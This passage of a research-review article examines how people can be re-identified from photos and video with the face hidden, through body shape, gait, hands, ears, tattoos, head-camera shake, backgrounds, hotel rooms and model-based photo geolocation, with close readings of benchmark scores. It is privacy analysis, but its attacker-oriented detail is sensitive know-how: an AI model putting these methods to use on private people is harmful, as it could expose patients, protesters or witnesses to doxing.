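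Li, Wen and Li's own model does far better than all of these, with an average rank-1 accuracy of 94.5% over six conditions, including infrared pictures taken at night. I would not use that number to judge a photo's safety, because the model receives a description of the person's build and other lasting traits along with each picture. A vision-language model wrote each description from several pictures of the same person, for all 270 people, including the 135 in the test. If the model also received these descriptions during the test, it had a hint about which pictures belonged together, which an attacker with one unidentified photo would not have.

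### What remains when the face is hidden

Most of the test pictures behind these scores show faces. CHIRLA's pictures are sharp enough to show facial detail, which is partly why the researchers chose it. So a score on a cloth-changing benchmark doesn't directly apply to a photo cropped at the neck.

Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, measured how much the face contributes to body recognition. They tested four body-recognition models on PRCC and on HumanID, a set of videos of people in different outfits, then covered every face a detector could find with a black box and ran the tests again. Accuracy fell for all four models on both datasets, on most measures. It fell more on HumanID, where identification is harder, and more for the two weaker models. Rank-1 accuracy and mAP fell more than rank-20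 accuracy, which counts a search as successful if the right person is anywhere in the top 20. Without faces, the models could still produce a useful shortlist, but they put the right person first less often.

The researchers also gave the body models only cropped faces. The models recognized people fairly well, though nobody had trained them specifically to recognize faces. On PRCC's small, poor-quality faces, one of them even beat a dedicated face-recognition model on an overall measure of how well it separated matching from non-matching pairs. So when faces are visible, a "body" model's score partly reflects face recognition. Dietlmeier and colleagues lost little accuracy by blurring faces, but Metz and colleagues point out that almost all of the datasets in that study showed people in unchanged clothes, which could make up for the missing face.

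A black box still leaves the hair, the ears and the outline of the head visible, and pictures in which the detector found no face have no box at all. Cropping at the neck should therefore reduce these models' accuracy more than the black box did.

The closest thing to a test without faces is DeepChange, a set of pictures from 17 real surveillance cameras in which people change their clothes and sometimes their hair. When Metz and colleagues ran a face detector on it, the detector found no face in about 97% of the pictures. Myers and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tested the same four models on 671 people from DeepChange, and they rearranged the data so that nobody wore the same outfit in the query and the gallery. They also tested the models on 2,697 people from MSMT17, whose clothes stay the same. LCRIM and NLCRIM are the two weaker models:

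| Model | MSMT17, same clothes: rank-1 | DeepChange, changed clothes: rank-1 | DeepChange: right person in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLCRIM | 54.3% | 15.4% | 47.9% |
| LCRIM | 52.6% | 13.4% | 44.4% |

The best of the four, Swin-BIDDS, scored 94.5% on MSMT17 and beat the previous record of 48% on DeepChange. Guessing would be right about once in 671 tries. So a good model can pick a person out of several hundred roughly half the time or better, even when the person has changed clothes and their face usually can't be detected. However, the model was trained on pictures of other people from the same cameras, and the test pictures still showed hair and head shape. A stranger with a headless photo from an unfamiliar camera would do worse, but it is hard to say by how much.

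The same models look much weaker when they are held to a low false match rate. At a rate of 0.1%, LCRIM accepted only 9% of true pairs on DeepChange, compared with 63% on MSMT17. With the DeepChange results, about 65% of its matches in a gallery of 50 people would be correct, but it would find only one target in eleven. In a gallery of 10,000, fewer than 1% of its matches would be correct.

Metz and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could read a person's gender from the embeddings, as well as the camera's viewing direction and even which dataset a picture came from. Publishing an embedding in place of a photo therefore still reveals personal information. When the researchers removed the directions in which the embeddings vary most, matching became more accurate, presumably because the biggest differences between pictures concern things that many people share, such as viewpoint.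 An attacker could do this to a ready-made model without retraining it.

### Recognition from a kilometre away

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, funds a programme called BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range) to recognize people in video shot from long distances or from drones, where the face may be a few blurred pixels. Its data include footage taken from close range to 1,000 metres, some through turbulent air. Myers and colleagues used almost 700,000 BRIAR pictures of 995 people for training, and every test item involved a change of clothes.

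FarSight, whose scores without a usable face appeared earlier, is a BRIAR project that researchers at Michigan State University have been developing since 2021. It finds and follows a person in the video, repairs some of the blur, and extracts features from the face, gait and body shape. It then combines these features and compares the result with a gallery of known people. Biometric Update's *Whole-body biometric recognition* reports that the system takes about three seconds to measure a person. Biometric Update's *Researchers develop biometric system that identifies people beyond the face* explains that the repair step uses a physical model of how air and optics distort an image. One configuration is meant for distances above 1,000 metres and steep camera angles.

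When the face was unusable, FarSight did almost as well from gait alone as from all its cues together, but a still photo doesn't show gait. From body shape alone, its true match rate was 47.8% at a false match rate of 0.1%. If those rates carried over to an office of 50 people, about 91% of the matches would be correct, compared with about 5% in a gallery of 10,000.

Myers and colleagues also tested their four models on BRIAR footage, and separately scored video with a visible face, without one, at long range, and from a drone. Swin-BIDDS was clearly the best, and they judged it consistently strong in all these conditions. Much of its advantage came from its larger input images, which suggests that body matching will improve as cameras get sharper.

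### How gait recognition works

Gait recognition starts with a video of someone walking. Software finds the person, follows them from frame to frame, and reduces the frames to silhouettes or skeletons.

A silhouette marks each pixel as person or background, which removes the face and all colour and texture. Older systems average the silhouettes over one walking cycle into a single grey image, called a gait energy image. Newer ones feed the whole sequence to a neural network, which returns an embedding. The system then ranks the walking videos in the gallery by how similar their embeddings are to this one, as it would with still pictures. A silhouette also shows the outline of the body, the coat and any bag, so a good score from silhouettes doesn't come from movement alone.

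A skeleton contains only the positions of joints such as the hips and knees. Topham, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Passive Gait Identification in Realistic and Uncontrolled Environments Using Deep Learning*, describe a system of this type. Standard software marks 25 points on the body in every frame. If something hides a point, the system estimates its position from the movement so far. It then calculates ten joint angles, for the elbow, shoulder, hip, knee and ankle on each side. For a joint B between two neighbouring points A and C, the angle is

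θ = arccos( (BA · BC) / (|BA| |BC|) )

For example, if the knee is at (0, 0), the hip at (0, 4) and the ankle at (1, −4), the knee angle is about 166°, a nearly straight leg. If the ankle is at (3, −3) instead, the angle is 135°, as in the middle of a step. The system records how these angles change over 0.965 seconds, the average length of a walking cycle. One network then classifies the camera view as from the side, at an oblique angle, or from the front or behind, and a second network trained for that view identifies the person.

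Software can recognize people from the movement of their joints even after they change clothes. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification Based On Skeleton Dynamics* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results using only joint data on CCVID, a video benchmark in which people change clothes.

### Gait scores in the laboratory and outside it

*AI security cameras may soon recognize your walk* (Vargas, July 2026) describes a gait system for footage in which faces are blurry, hidden or too small to trust. The system, which Topham and colleagues published that spring, named the right person 98.66% of the time. Accuracy was 98.0% when people put on or took off a coat or jacket, 97.9% outdoors, and 99.9% from directly in front or behind.

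The design of the test explains much of this. The dataset contains 64 or 65 people (the paper gives both numbers), who each walked eight metres 24 times past cameras at fixed positions. The researchers trained the system on 80% of each person's videos and tested it on the other 20%, so it only had to match each test video to someone in its training data. It had no option for "none of them". Its input included the position of every joint in the picture as well as the angles. With cameras at fixed distances, those positions reveal a person's height, so the system could have relied on height as much as gait.

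The same paper reports 97.7% on a second dataset, with over 100 people, and 99.1% on a third, with 35. The network can only choose from a fixed list of names, so the researchers must have trained it again on some videos of the new people. These scores therefore don't show that it would recognize someone from a single clip.

Missing frames reduced accuracy much more than coats did. Deleting every second frame cut accuracy to 42.7%, and estimating the missing positions raised it to only 69.3%. Deleting one frame in ten cut it to 79.8%, but estimation restored it to 95.2%.

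Researchers usually sort gait datasets into controlled and "in the wild", and *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) describes the main ones. CASIA-B, the classic controlled set, has 124 people walking normally, carrying a bag, or wearing different clothes, filmed by eleven cameras 18 degrees apart. *Occluded Gait Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (2026) follows the usual practice of leaving out comparisons between videos from the same angle, which would be too easy. CCPG has only 200 people but many changes of clothes. GREW has 26,345 people filmed by 882 cameras. Gait3D has about 4,000 people filmed by 39 cameras in a supermarket, according to *DPAGait* (2026).

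Scores are lower on footage shot outside the lab. The model in *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reached a rank-1 accuracy of 76.7% on Gait3D and 81.0% on GREW. Those scores are still high for galleries of this kind, but many of the shoppers in Gait3D, which was filmed in a supermarket, were probably recorded twice on the same visit, wearing the same coat and carrying the same basket. On SUSTech1K, an outdoor set of 1,050 people, *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 64.8% when people had changed clothes, and presents this as a remarkable result.

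In all these tests, the model had trained on other people from the same dataset. Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026), in *GaitFace*, show what happens without that advantage. They filmed people at long range and ran four existing gait models on the footage with no further training. The test has two versions, and these are the rank-1 scores for one of them:

| Model | Training data | Normal walk | Using a phone | Carrying a bag | Changed clothes |
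|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGaitV2 | GREW | 28.7% | 26.6% | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| GaitBase | GREW | 21.0% | 18.8% | 20.0% | 15.9% |
| GaitGL | CASIA-B | 8.5% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.4% |
| BiggerGait | CCPG | 3.2% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.9% |

In the other version, scores ranged from 7.7% to 26.8%, and changing clothes mattered less. A phone, a bag or a new coat lowers the score by at most about five points in either version. Unfamiliar footage lowers it far more. The best models get about 80% on GREW, but the models trained on GREW got less than 30% here. Those two models still did best, and GREW is the biggest and most varied of the three training sets, so larger training sets may narrow the gap. For now, a stranger who downloads a gait model and runs it on a clip from someone's phone should expect to be wrong most of the time. Someone who can train on footage from the same cameras, such as the owner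 of a building's security system, has a much better chance of identifying people.

### What each cue needs, and which crops remove it

None of these studies tested pictures cropped at the neck, but the methods make clear what each one has to see.

| Cue | What the attacker needs | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Height | The figure from head to foot, and something of known size or a known camera position | Cropping the head or feet; a plain background with nothing to measure against |
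| Build and proportions | Most of the figure, in clothes that aren't too loose, and a named full-length picture to compare | Close-ups; cropping at the waist, which removes leg length; bulky coats |
| Posture | The torso and hips, preferably in several pictures | Close-ups; poses that the photographer arranges |
| Gait | About a second or more of walking with the legs in view, and a named walking video to compare | Releasing a still photo; filming someone seated; cropping out the legs |

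Cropping a walking video at the neck removes almost no information about gait. All ten joint angles in Topham and colleagues' system are below the neck. Filming from behind doesn't help either, because that system scored highest on front and rear views. A clip of a patient walking with the head out of frame looks anonymous but keeps the cue that FarSight relied on most. Topham and colleagues included only adults with a healthy gait, so their results don't cover patients, but a limp or an unusual stride would presumably make someone easier to recognize.

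To identify someone by gait, a stranger needs named footage of that person to compare against, and this protects most people. Named full-length photos are common on social media, but named videos of someone walking steadily past a camera are much rarer. A hospital, an employer with security cameras or a sports club may have plenty of them. Relatives and colleagues don't need any, because they have watched the person walk for years, and psychologists showed in the 1970s that people can recognize each other by gait.

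## Close-ups and first-person video

A photo of a hand holding a cup doesn't show how the person walks and shows little of their build, so software that matches bodies has almost nothing to compare. The same is true of most first-person video. Identification then has to rely on details of the skin or, in video, on how the picture shakes.

### Hands and wrists

*Hand Biometrics in Digital Forensics* (2024) collects results from many years of matching hands in the laboratory. In one study, 458 people laid their right hand on a flatbed scanner. Software that checked whether two scans showed the same hand was right 97–98% of the time. In another study, with 918 people, the equal error rate was 1% for left hands and 1.16% for right hands. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly matches different people as often as it fails to match the same person.

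With a 1% error rate, about 67% of the matches would be right in a gallery of 50 people, but only about 1% would be right in a gallery of 10,000. That error rate is ten times the false match rate used in the gallery arithmetic at the start.

Scans are also far easier to match than photos, in which fingers bend, hide behind objects and catch the light from one side. *Improving Hand Recognition in Uncontrolled and Uncooperative Environments* (2023) uses a public database of 2,035 hands photographed palm side up in such conditions. Its researchers marked more than 250,000 points on these hands, which lets software learn to line them up before comparing them. *CLIP-HandID* (2025) starts with CLIP, a model that has learned to match pictures with captions. For each person in the training data, the system learns an invented word that stands for the look of their hand, including its veins and knuckles.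 It puts that word into the caption "a photo of a … hand", then trains the part of CLIP that processes pictures to match the caption.

The accuracy of wrist identification depends heavily on the test. In *A Study on Wrist Identification for Forensic Investigation* (2019), one method ranked the correct wrist first for 91.9% of queries in one experiment, 38.6% in a second and 24.9% in a third. In the third, the correct wrist was still among the top 30 for 56.6% of queries. A police examiner can check 30 wrists by eye in a day, so even that result is useful in an investigation.

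These tools exist because people who hide their faces tend to forget to hide their hands. According to *Object Detection Approaches to Identifying Hand Images with High Forensic Values* (2024), the back of the hand and the forearm are the parts that cameras capture most often. An examiner can usually photograph a suspect's hands for comparison. A stranger needs pictures of hands with names attached, which most people have never deliberately published. Exceptions include a potter who posts videos of her work under her own name and anyone who shows off a ring in a sharp photo.

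### Ears, tattoos and scars

Cropping at the neck removes the ears, but a shot from behind or from the side often shows one. A gallery of ears is easy to build because ordinary portraits contain them. *How Does Bilateral Ear Symmetry Affect Deep Ear Features?* (2025) describes using an ear detector to extract 234,651 ear images of 660 people from an existing face dataset.

Matching ears in everyday photos is much harder. In a study that the same paper reviews, aligning the ears using 55 landmarks on each helped, but the best method still reached only 30% rank-1 accuracy on the AWEx benchmark. Rank-1 accuracy dropped by 35% when another team compared left ears with mirror images of right ears. An attacker therefore does best with a picture of the same side of the head, labelled with the person's name. The software needs little computing power, though. *EdgeEar* (Lendering, Ribeiro and colleagues,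 2025) describes a model with under two million parameters, about a fiftieth of the size of the leading model, that had the lowest equal error rate on a 2023 benchmark of ears in uncontrolled photos.

Human specialists can also match the crevices of an ear to those in a grainy photo, according to *Measuring the Decisions of Human Facial Forensic Examiners*, from the US standards agency NIST, which is evaluating these specialists. Because they have to make each comparison by hand, their skill is better suited to confirming a suspicion than to searching for someone across a city.

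Tattoos carry more information than ears because people choose them, and they stay the same when a person changes clothes. Police already use them to identify people. *Tattoo Image Search at Scale* (2018) builds on systems for identifying suspects and victims, work on matching sketched tattoos to photographs, and a NIST challenge for tattoo recognition software. The US format for exchanging fingerprints and face pictures also covers scars, marks and tattoos.

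How easily a tattoo identifies someone depends more on its design than on matching software. If one person in 2,000 has a small swallow on the left wrist, about five people in a town of 10,000 have one, so a viewer would need to combine it with other clues such as age and build. A full sleeve by a particular artist may be unique, and the artist may have posted it online with the client's name. A viewer can search the web for a description of it without any matching software. Scars and birthmarks fall between these cases, because fewer people post pictures of them but relatives and former partners know them well.

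### Clinical photographs cropped to a lesion

A dermatologist who crops a photo to a rash removes the face, the body's outline and usually the room. *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) says that matching people by their skin patterns "remains a hypothetical threat". It gives more practical warnings about information stored in the file, text printed onto the image, and careless handling of phones and memory cards.

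Calling the risk of identification "hypothetical" seems fair for a lesion on a patch of forearm, because an attacker would need a named picture of the same patch. The word fits less well when the lesion is on a hand, because researchers already match people by their hands, or when the crop includes the edge of a tattoo.

*Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (2024) describes SCIN, an open collection of skin photos, and precautions that show what besides the face can identify a patient. The researchers warned volunteers that someone might re-identify them, and asked them not to upload pictures with identifying features or post the same pictures on social media. They ran every picture through a reverse web search and dropped any that had a near-identical public copy. They also removed the hidden data that cameras store in image files and masked any text in the frame.

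They also made the details published with the pictures less specific. Ages appear only in ten-year bands. Where fewer than ten people shared a combination of potentially identifying details, the team changed some of those details to "unknown" or merged them into a larger group. For example, if only six contributors were women in their eighties, the file would no longer single out those six. The licence forbids users from trying to re-identify anyone.

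The reverse image search probably protects volunteers most against strangers, since a stranger who finds an exact copy with a name beside it can identify the person without matching skin. But the search can only find copies that are public that day, and a volunteer can post the same photo in a patient forum a month later. None of these steps does much to prevent recognition by a sister who has seen the rash and the mole next to it. Neither team tried to match lesion close-ups to people, so there is no error rate to compare with the ones for hands.

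### How a head-worn camera records a walk

Each step lifts, drops and tilts the head, so video from a head-mounted camera bounces in time with the wearer's steps. While gait recognition measures a walk by filming the person walking, this shaking can be used to measure the walk of the person wearing the camera.

*An Egocentric Look at Video Photographer Identity* (Hoshen and Peleg, 2014) tested whether camera shake identifies the wearer. The system divides each frame into a grid of 10 × 5 blocks and estimates the optical flow, which is how far the contents of each block moved sideways and vertically since the previous frame. At 15 frames a second, a four-second window gives 60 frames with 100 measurements each. The system discards the picture itself, including the road, the weather and the wearer's hands.

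They tried two ways of turning these 6,000 numbers into a name. The older technique comes from speech recognition. It treats each block's motion as a series f and finds the nine weights that best predict the next value from the previous nine:

f(t) ≈ a₁ f(t − 1) + a₂ f(t − 2) + … + a₉ f(t − 9)

People with different strides get different weights, and a classifier learns to match the weights to each person. The newer technique uses a small neural network whose filters each cover 20 frames, slightly longer than a step. The network learns which rhythms help identify people, regardless of exactly when a step starts. For longer clips, the system analyses overlapping windows and picks the person who is most probable across all of them, so one unusual window has little effect on the result.

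For the main experiment, 32 people walked along the same road for about seven minutes with a GoPro on a baseball cap. They did it again the same day with a different camera and cap, and 20 of them returned a week later with a third camera. The system trained on the first walk. These are its results for 12-second clips:

| Test | Speech-style weights | Neural network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day, 32 people | 81% | 90% | 3% |
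| A week later, 20 people | 76% | 91% | 5% |

Everyone walked the same road, so the system could not tell them apart by location, and switching cameras kept it from relying on a quirk of one lens. Several people had also changed their shoes a week later. With four seconds of video, the system reached 77% accuracy on the same day.

Subtracting each frame's average motion, which is roughly what simple stabilization does, lowered accuracy only from 90% to 86%. Hoshen and Peleg thought more elaborate stabilization might lower it further. Later researchers have built methods that deliberately disturb the motion.

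The system recognized people only while they walked, so a video of someone chopping onions would give it no steps to measure. It also failed when people turned their heads sharply or something large moved through the view. The 90% figure comes from a closed set of 32 people, and the system had several minutes of named walking video of each. When it had to decide whether a clip came from one particular person, its equal error rate was 8.1%. At that rate, if it compared a clip against a gallery of 50 people, only about 19% of the matches it reported would be right. For people the network had never trained on, the equal error rate was 15.5%.

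Motion can identify people in far larger groups when the measurements are better. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023) used head and hand movements recorded by virtual reality equipment, which tracks three points on the body directly. The result shows how distinctive movement can be, but ordinary video may not capture enough of it to identify people this way. A head-worn camera reveals only the head's movement, through the shaking of the picture.

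### EgoPrivacy: searching for the wearer

Most first-person video, including video that companies collect to train robots, shows hands at work. *Whose hand is this?* (Tsutsui, Fu and Crandall, 2020) studied whether the colour, shape, skin texture and depth of hands can identify the camera wearer as they gesture. The EgoPrivacy benchmark by Li and colleagues lets a model use anything in the frame.

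The main data are 5,625 clips from Ego-Exo4D, a collection of videos of people practising skilled activities, filmed by a camera they wear and by others around them. The clips show 839 people in 131 places, though a table in the paper counts 819 people. Nobody appears in both the training and test parts of Ego-Exo4D, so the models had to recognize people who were not in their training data. To test the models on unfamiliar footage, the researchers used 4,000 clips from Charades-Ego, in which 112 people filmed everyday activities in their homes.

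The benchmark has seven tasks. Three are multiple-choice questions about the wearer's gender, race and age. Paid annotators supplied the correct answers by watching the outside footage. The other four tasks are searches. Two are for the wearer, one through other first-person clips and one through outside footage, and the other two are for the place and the exact moment.

Li and colleagues gave the attacker up to four capabilities. The weakest attacker uses a ready-made model unchanged. The next has labelled clips of other people and can fine-tune the model (train it further on the task). Another has a pool of outside footage that may include the wearer, such as recordings from a school's cameras. The last knows that several clips come from one person, for example because they are on the same account.

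These are the best rank-1 scores for the searches:

| Search | Ready-made model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer's other first-person clips | 4.9% | 81.3% |
| Outside footage of the wearer | 7.3% | 50.3% |
| Clips from the same place | 28.6% | 89.2% |
| Outside footage of the same moment | 2.0% | 15.4% |
| Charades-Ego: other first-person clips | 5.0% | 72.5% |
| Charades-Ego: outside footage of the wearer | 6.7% | 45.3% |

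In the Ego-Exo4D identity searches, a single random guess among about 175 people would be right 0.57% of the time. With five guesses, the fine-tuned model found another first-person clip from the same camera wearer 97.3% of the time and footage of them from an outside camera 66.8% of the time. Accuracy was only 5 to 9 percentage points lower on Charades-Ego, which the model had not trained on.

According to the abstract, the weakest attacker, who uses ready-made models, can recover identity, scene, gender and race with 70–80% accuracy. But in the paper's tables, the best ready-made model reached only 7.3% for identity and 28.6% for scene. The discussion of the results agrees with the tables and describes identity as protected against this attacker. The tables are the better guide, so in 2025 a stranger without training data would nearly always have failed to identify the wearer.

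Gender and race are easier to predict. Ready-made models reached up to 73.2% accuracy on gender and 65.4% on race, compared with 60.7% and 54.2% for always guessing the most common answer. Their accuracy on age was 79.6%, almost the same as the 79.5% from always guessing the most common age group.

#### Fetching outside footage first

The third capability leads to what Li and colleagues call a retrieval-augmented attack. The attacker trains a model to produce similar embeddings for a first-person clip and outside footage of the person wearing the camera. Given a new clip, the model finds the few closest videos in the pool of outside footage. A second model then guesses the wearer's gender, race or age from the new clip and from each of those videos, and the attacker combines the guesses by a vote.

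With one ready-made model, this raised accuracy from 73.2% to 79.5% for gender and from 54.0% to 69.1% for race. The vote can improve even when the search returns the wrong person, because that person often has the right gender or race. The top result was the right person about half the time, but it had the right gender 82% of the time and the right race 83% of the time. The researchers tested the attack only on these traits. Identifying someone takes only the search, which has the 50.3% rank-1 accuracy shown in the table.

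### Do the matched clips share a room?

In a search for the wearer's other clips, any clip of the same person counts as correct. Li and colleagues do not report excluding clips from the same session or room, or clips that show the same clothes. Ego-Exo4D recordings often contain several attempts at one activity, averaging 2.6 minutes each. Two attempts at cooking an omelette would show the same pan, worktop and sleeves.

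The place alone probably doesn't explain the 81%. The dataset has about six people per place, so a model that recognized only the kitchen and then guessed would be right about one time in six. The model probably also uses something about the person or the session, but the benchmark can't distinguish recognizing someone's hands from recognizing their clothes. The room could explain more of the result on Charades-Ego, because people filmed at home and a familiar sofa may be enough to link two clips.

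The walking rhythm that Hoshen and Peleg measured is an unlikely explanation, because the models in EgoPrivacy saw eight frames per clip by default, too few to follow a stride. When the researchers checked which parts of the frame influenced a model's guesses about personal traits, the hands stood out. Yet a classifier trained on 11,000 clean pictures of hands guessed gender correctly only 45% of the time, worse than chance. What it learned from those pictures evidently did not carry over to hands in motion.

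Oh and colleagues' system lost about two thirds of its accuracy on blacked-out heads when the photos came from different events, and the drop for first-person clips might be smaller or larger. Until someone tests the same wearers on another day, in another room and in other clothes, the 81% is best read as the chance of linking clips from one recording project. That is still a problem for anyone who publishes such a project, because a single clip that reveals the wearer's name would identify them in the others.

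### Picking the wearer out of someone else's footage

Suppose a man films a street protest with a camera on his glasses and posts the video without showing himself, and a television crew films the same crowd at the same moment. *Who Is Ego?* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) presents EgoRay, a system that takes one picture from a worn camera and one from an outside camera and works out which person in the outside picture is wearing the camera.

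EgoRay identifies the camera wearer by geometry rather than by appearance, because the wearer has to be standing where the camera is. A 3D reconstruction model looks at the first-person picture and the outside picture and estimates where the two cameras are relative to each other. EgoRay then works out where the first-person camera would appear in the outside picture and measures the angle between that point and each person there. The angle is enough to identify the wearer in most cases. If one person is standing behind another, EgoRay also compares their estimated distances from the camera. It picks the person with the best combined score as the wearer.

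The researchers assembled 1.16 million pairs of pictures, about half real and half simulated, from cameras on people, robots, cars, animals and drones. Before training on these pairs, the method averaged 95.7% on seven real sets with human wearers. After training on them and then adapting to unlabelled test pictures, it averaged 98.9%.

Vision-language models can do this as well. On real human wearers, Claude Opus, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored between 90.3% and 92.5%. EgoRay scored 96.7–98.2% on the same pictures and took about 0.4 seconds per picture, compared with 7 to 22 seconds for the vision-language models. Two human annotators scored 95.2% and 97.9% on a sample of 580 pictures, taking about five seconds on each.

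A mirror test confirms that EgoRay relies on geometry. Flipping the outside picture left to right keeps every person and object in it but makes the camera positions inconsistent. On a sample that included non-human wearers, the flip cut EgoRay's score from 83.2 to 12.3, on a scale adjusted so that guessing scores zero. GPT-6 Astra's score fell only from 56.0 to 45.7, so it must depend more on other clues. EgoRay could therefore work on a wearer who has changed jackets and hidden their face, if the two cameras see enough of the same scene.

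The real tests were fairly easy in one respect, since half of the real pictures with human wearers had two candidates or fewer. The simulated ones typically had seven, with the cameras further apart, and EgoRay's adjusted score was 10 points lower on the simulated human sets. EgoRay also does poorly when candidates appear very close together in the outside camera's view, and underwater, where the two views have little in common.

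Its weakest point for identification is a wearer who isn't in the outside picture at all. The main test guarantees that one of the candidates is the wearer. In a separate test, the system had to find the people itself and could answer that the wearer was absent. The table shows how well it judged whether the wearer was there, averaged over pictures with and without the wearer, so that guessing would score 50%:

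| Real set | Picked the right person, wearer present | Judged correctly whether the wearer was there |
|---|---|---|
| EgoHumans | 99.8% | 89.0% |
| Ego4D-TF | 96.4% | 81.1% |
| CoMind | 99.2% | 75.7% |
| CORE4D-Real | 99.8% | 62.3% |

An attacker who searches a crowd for someone standing just outside the shot could easily accuse a bystander.

The system also needs two pictures from the same moment, and finding that moment was the hardest search in EgoPrivacy, at 15.4%. But a caption, an upload time or a recognizable event can often narrow the moment to a few minutes, and an attacker can then line up the two videos by something both show, such as a passing bus. This links a video that never shows its maker to someone else's footage of that person, quite possibly with their face visible. Jin and colleagues list journalists, protesters and witnesses among the people this could expose.

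## Rooms, streets and objects in the background

EgoRay finds a camera wearer by working out where the camera stood. Cropping the face out of an ordinary photo also leaves a record of the place, such as the kitchen, street or office around the person. Someone can match that background to another picture of the same place, perhaps one with a name attached. The background can also reveal where the place is, which narrows the candidates even if nobody has published another picture of it. Piano, Basci and colleagues (2024) warn in *Latent Diffusion Models for Attribute-Preserving Image Anonymization* that when software replaces only a face or body, someone could use the background to find the original picture.

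### How much re-ID models rely on the background

A re-ID model is meant to compare people, but the box around a person always includes some background. *Person Re-Identification* (2022), a small study, tested four existing models on pictures with the background masked out. All four became less accurate, and the researchers concluded that the models had partly learned the backgrounds. Some of the loss may have occurred because the models had never trained on masked pictures.

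Camera bias is better evidence. A fixed camera films the same wall or pavement all day, so its pictures share a background. Song, Park and Lee (2025), in *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification*, found that embeddings depend partly on which camera took the picture, and more so on footage unlike the training data. *DART³* (2025) attributes this bias essentially to the background, and suggests that each camera shifts its embeddings by a roughly constant amount:

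embedding ≈ (part due to the person) + (part due to the camera)

If so, subtracting the average embedding of a camera's pictures should remove most of the shift. Song and colleagues found that simple normalization of the embeddings reduces the bias without retraining the model.

Re-ID researchers treat the background as a source of error, because it makes two strangers in front of the same wall look alike. It may help someone trying to link faceless photos, because a person's photos are often taken in the same living room. *Person Re-identification with Bias-controlled Adversarial Training* (2019) notes that benchmarks leave correct matches with the same bias, such as the same camera view, out of the score. A published re-ID score is therefore a poor guide to how easily software could link two photos taken on the same sofa.

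On the standard benchmarks, the background seems to matter only moderately. *Background Matters Too* (2025) describes a model that learns to separate the person from the surroundings. The full method raised rank-1 accuracy from 88.0% to 91.5% on DukeMTMC and from 84.8% to 86.6% on CUHK03.

### Matching the photographer

Two pictures can also match because the same person took both. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that locate a photo by finding the most similar picture in a database and copying its location. It treated each account as one photographer. For 568 Flickr photos, the most similar picture came from the same account as the test photo, and its location was within 1 km of the right answer 78% of the time. With the best match from any other account, that fell to 5%.

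Living near the places one photographs explains only part of this. In a second collection, of street-level pictures, the top match came from the same photographer 58% of the time. If the system had considered only how far away the pictures were, the figure would have been 32%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a photographer's pictures share traces of the camera and shooting habits.

The study examined this as a flaw in benchmarks, not as a way to identify people. But a similar search could link an anonymous photo to the named account of the person who took it, even if the photos on that account show different rooms.

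### Recognizing hotel rooms

Researchers have worked most on recognizing hotel rooms, because traffickers often photograph victims in them. According to *Computer Vision for Multimedia Geolocation in Human Trafficking Investigation* (2024), finding the hotel can help investigators locate past, present and potential victims.

*Hotels-50K* (Stylianou, Xuan and colleagues, 2019) collected about a million pictures of 50,000 hotels, most from travel websites and the rest from TraffickCam, an app where travellers upload photos of their rooms. The test used nearly 18,000 app photos from 5,000 of the hotels, and no traveller contributed to both the training and test pictures. The model turned each photo into 256 numbers and ranked the database pictures by their cosine similarity to the test photo.

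The top-ranked picture came from the right hotel 8.1% of the time, about 4,000 times as often as guessing would. The right hotel appeared among the top 100 pictures 34.8% of the time, and an investigator could check those pictures by hand.

Rooms in one hotel can differ a lot, especially after a renovation, while different hotels in a chain often buy the same headboards and curtains. The model named the right chain 42.5% of the time, far more often than the right hotel. Photos from actual investigations are even harder to match. *The 2021 Hotel-ID to Combat Human Trafficking Competition Dataset* (Kamath, Rolwes and colleagues, 2021) describes them as often low in quality and taken from odd angles, with much of the view blocked.

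Later work compares objects instead of whole rooms. *Design and Evaluation of Camera-Centric Mobile Crowdsourcing Applications* (2024) describes a method that splits a photo into objects such as lamps, beds and curtains, finds the nearest match for each, and identifies the hotel by a vote among the matches. *Plug to Place* (2025) uses electrical sockets, whose shape differs between countries. Investigators also need to see why a system chose a hotel, so in *TraffickCam* (2019), Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless worked on showing which parts of a picture led to the match.

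A model that can search the web does not need a special database to identify a room. In one example in *Neos* (2026), a model was given two photos of a room and asked which Los Angeles hotel they showed. It ran a reverse image search, which suggested a hotel chain, and then compared the kitchen shelves and wall pattern with pictures of one property. It also enlarged the television in the second photo and found the word "Bonvoy", the name of Marriott's loyalty scheme. The model answered correctly, but a single example does not show how often this method works.

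A home's mix of furniture is more distinctive than a hotel room's, but few homes appear on travel websites. To identify one from its background, a stranger would need a property listing or something the resident had posted.

### DoxBench and the figures people quote from it

Other researchers try to work out where a photo was taken when the file contains no GPS data. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes DoxBench, the best-known test from that year. The researchers took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California, including staged selfies and pictures of homes. They removed nothing from the scenes, so house numbers and licence plates could be visible. They gave each photo to a model with the question "Where is it?" They also gave the task to 268 people with little experience of locating photos.

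| Who answered | Share of pictures answered | Median error on answered pictures | Within 564 m, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.8% | 5.46 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.35 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.63 km | 19.7% |

Many later papers quote the 5.46 km error for o3, but it covers only the pictures that o3 answered, and the researchers removed extreme errors before calculating it. At most about 40% of all the pictures can therefore have had an error that small. The distance is also less alarming than it sounds, because a circle of that radius in a city with 3,000 people per square kilometre holds about 280,000 people.

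The last column matters more for privacy. California law treats a location as precise if it places someone within 1,850 feet, or 564 metres. A circle with that radius covers one square kilometre, which holds about 3,000 people in the same city. The model o3 got that close for about one picture in seven.

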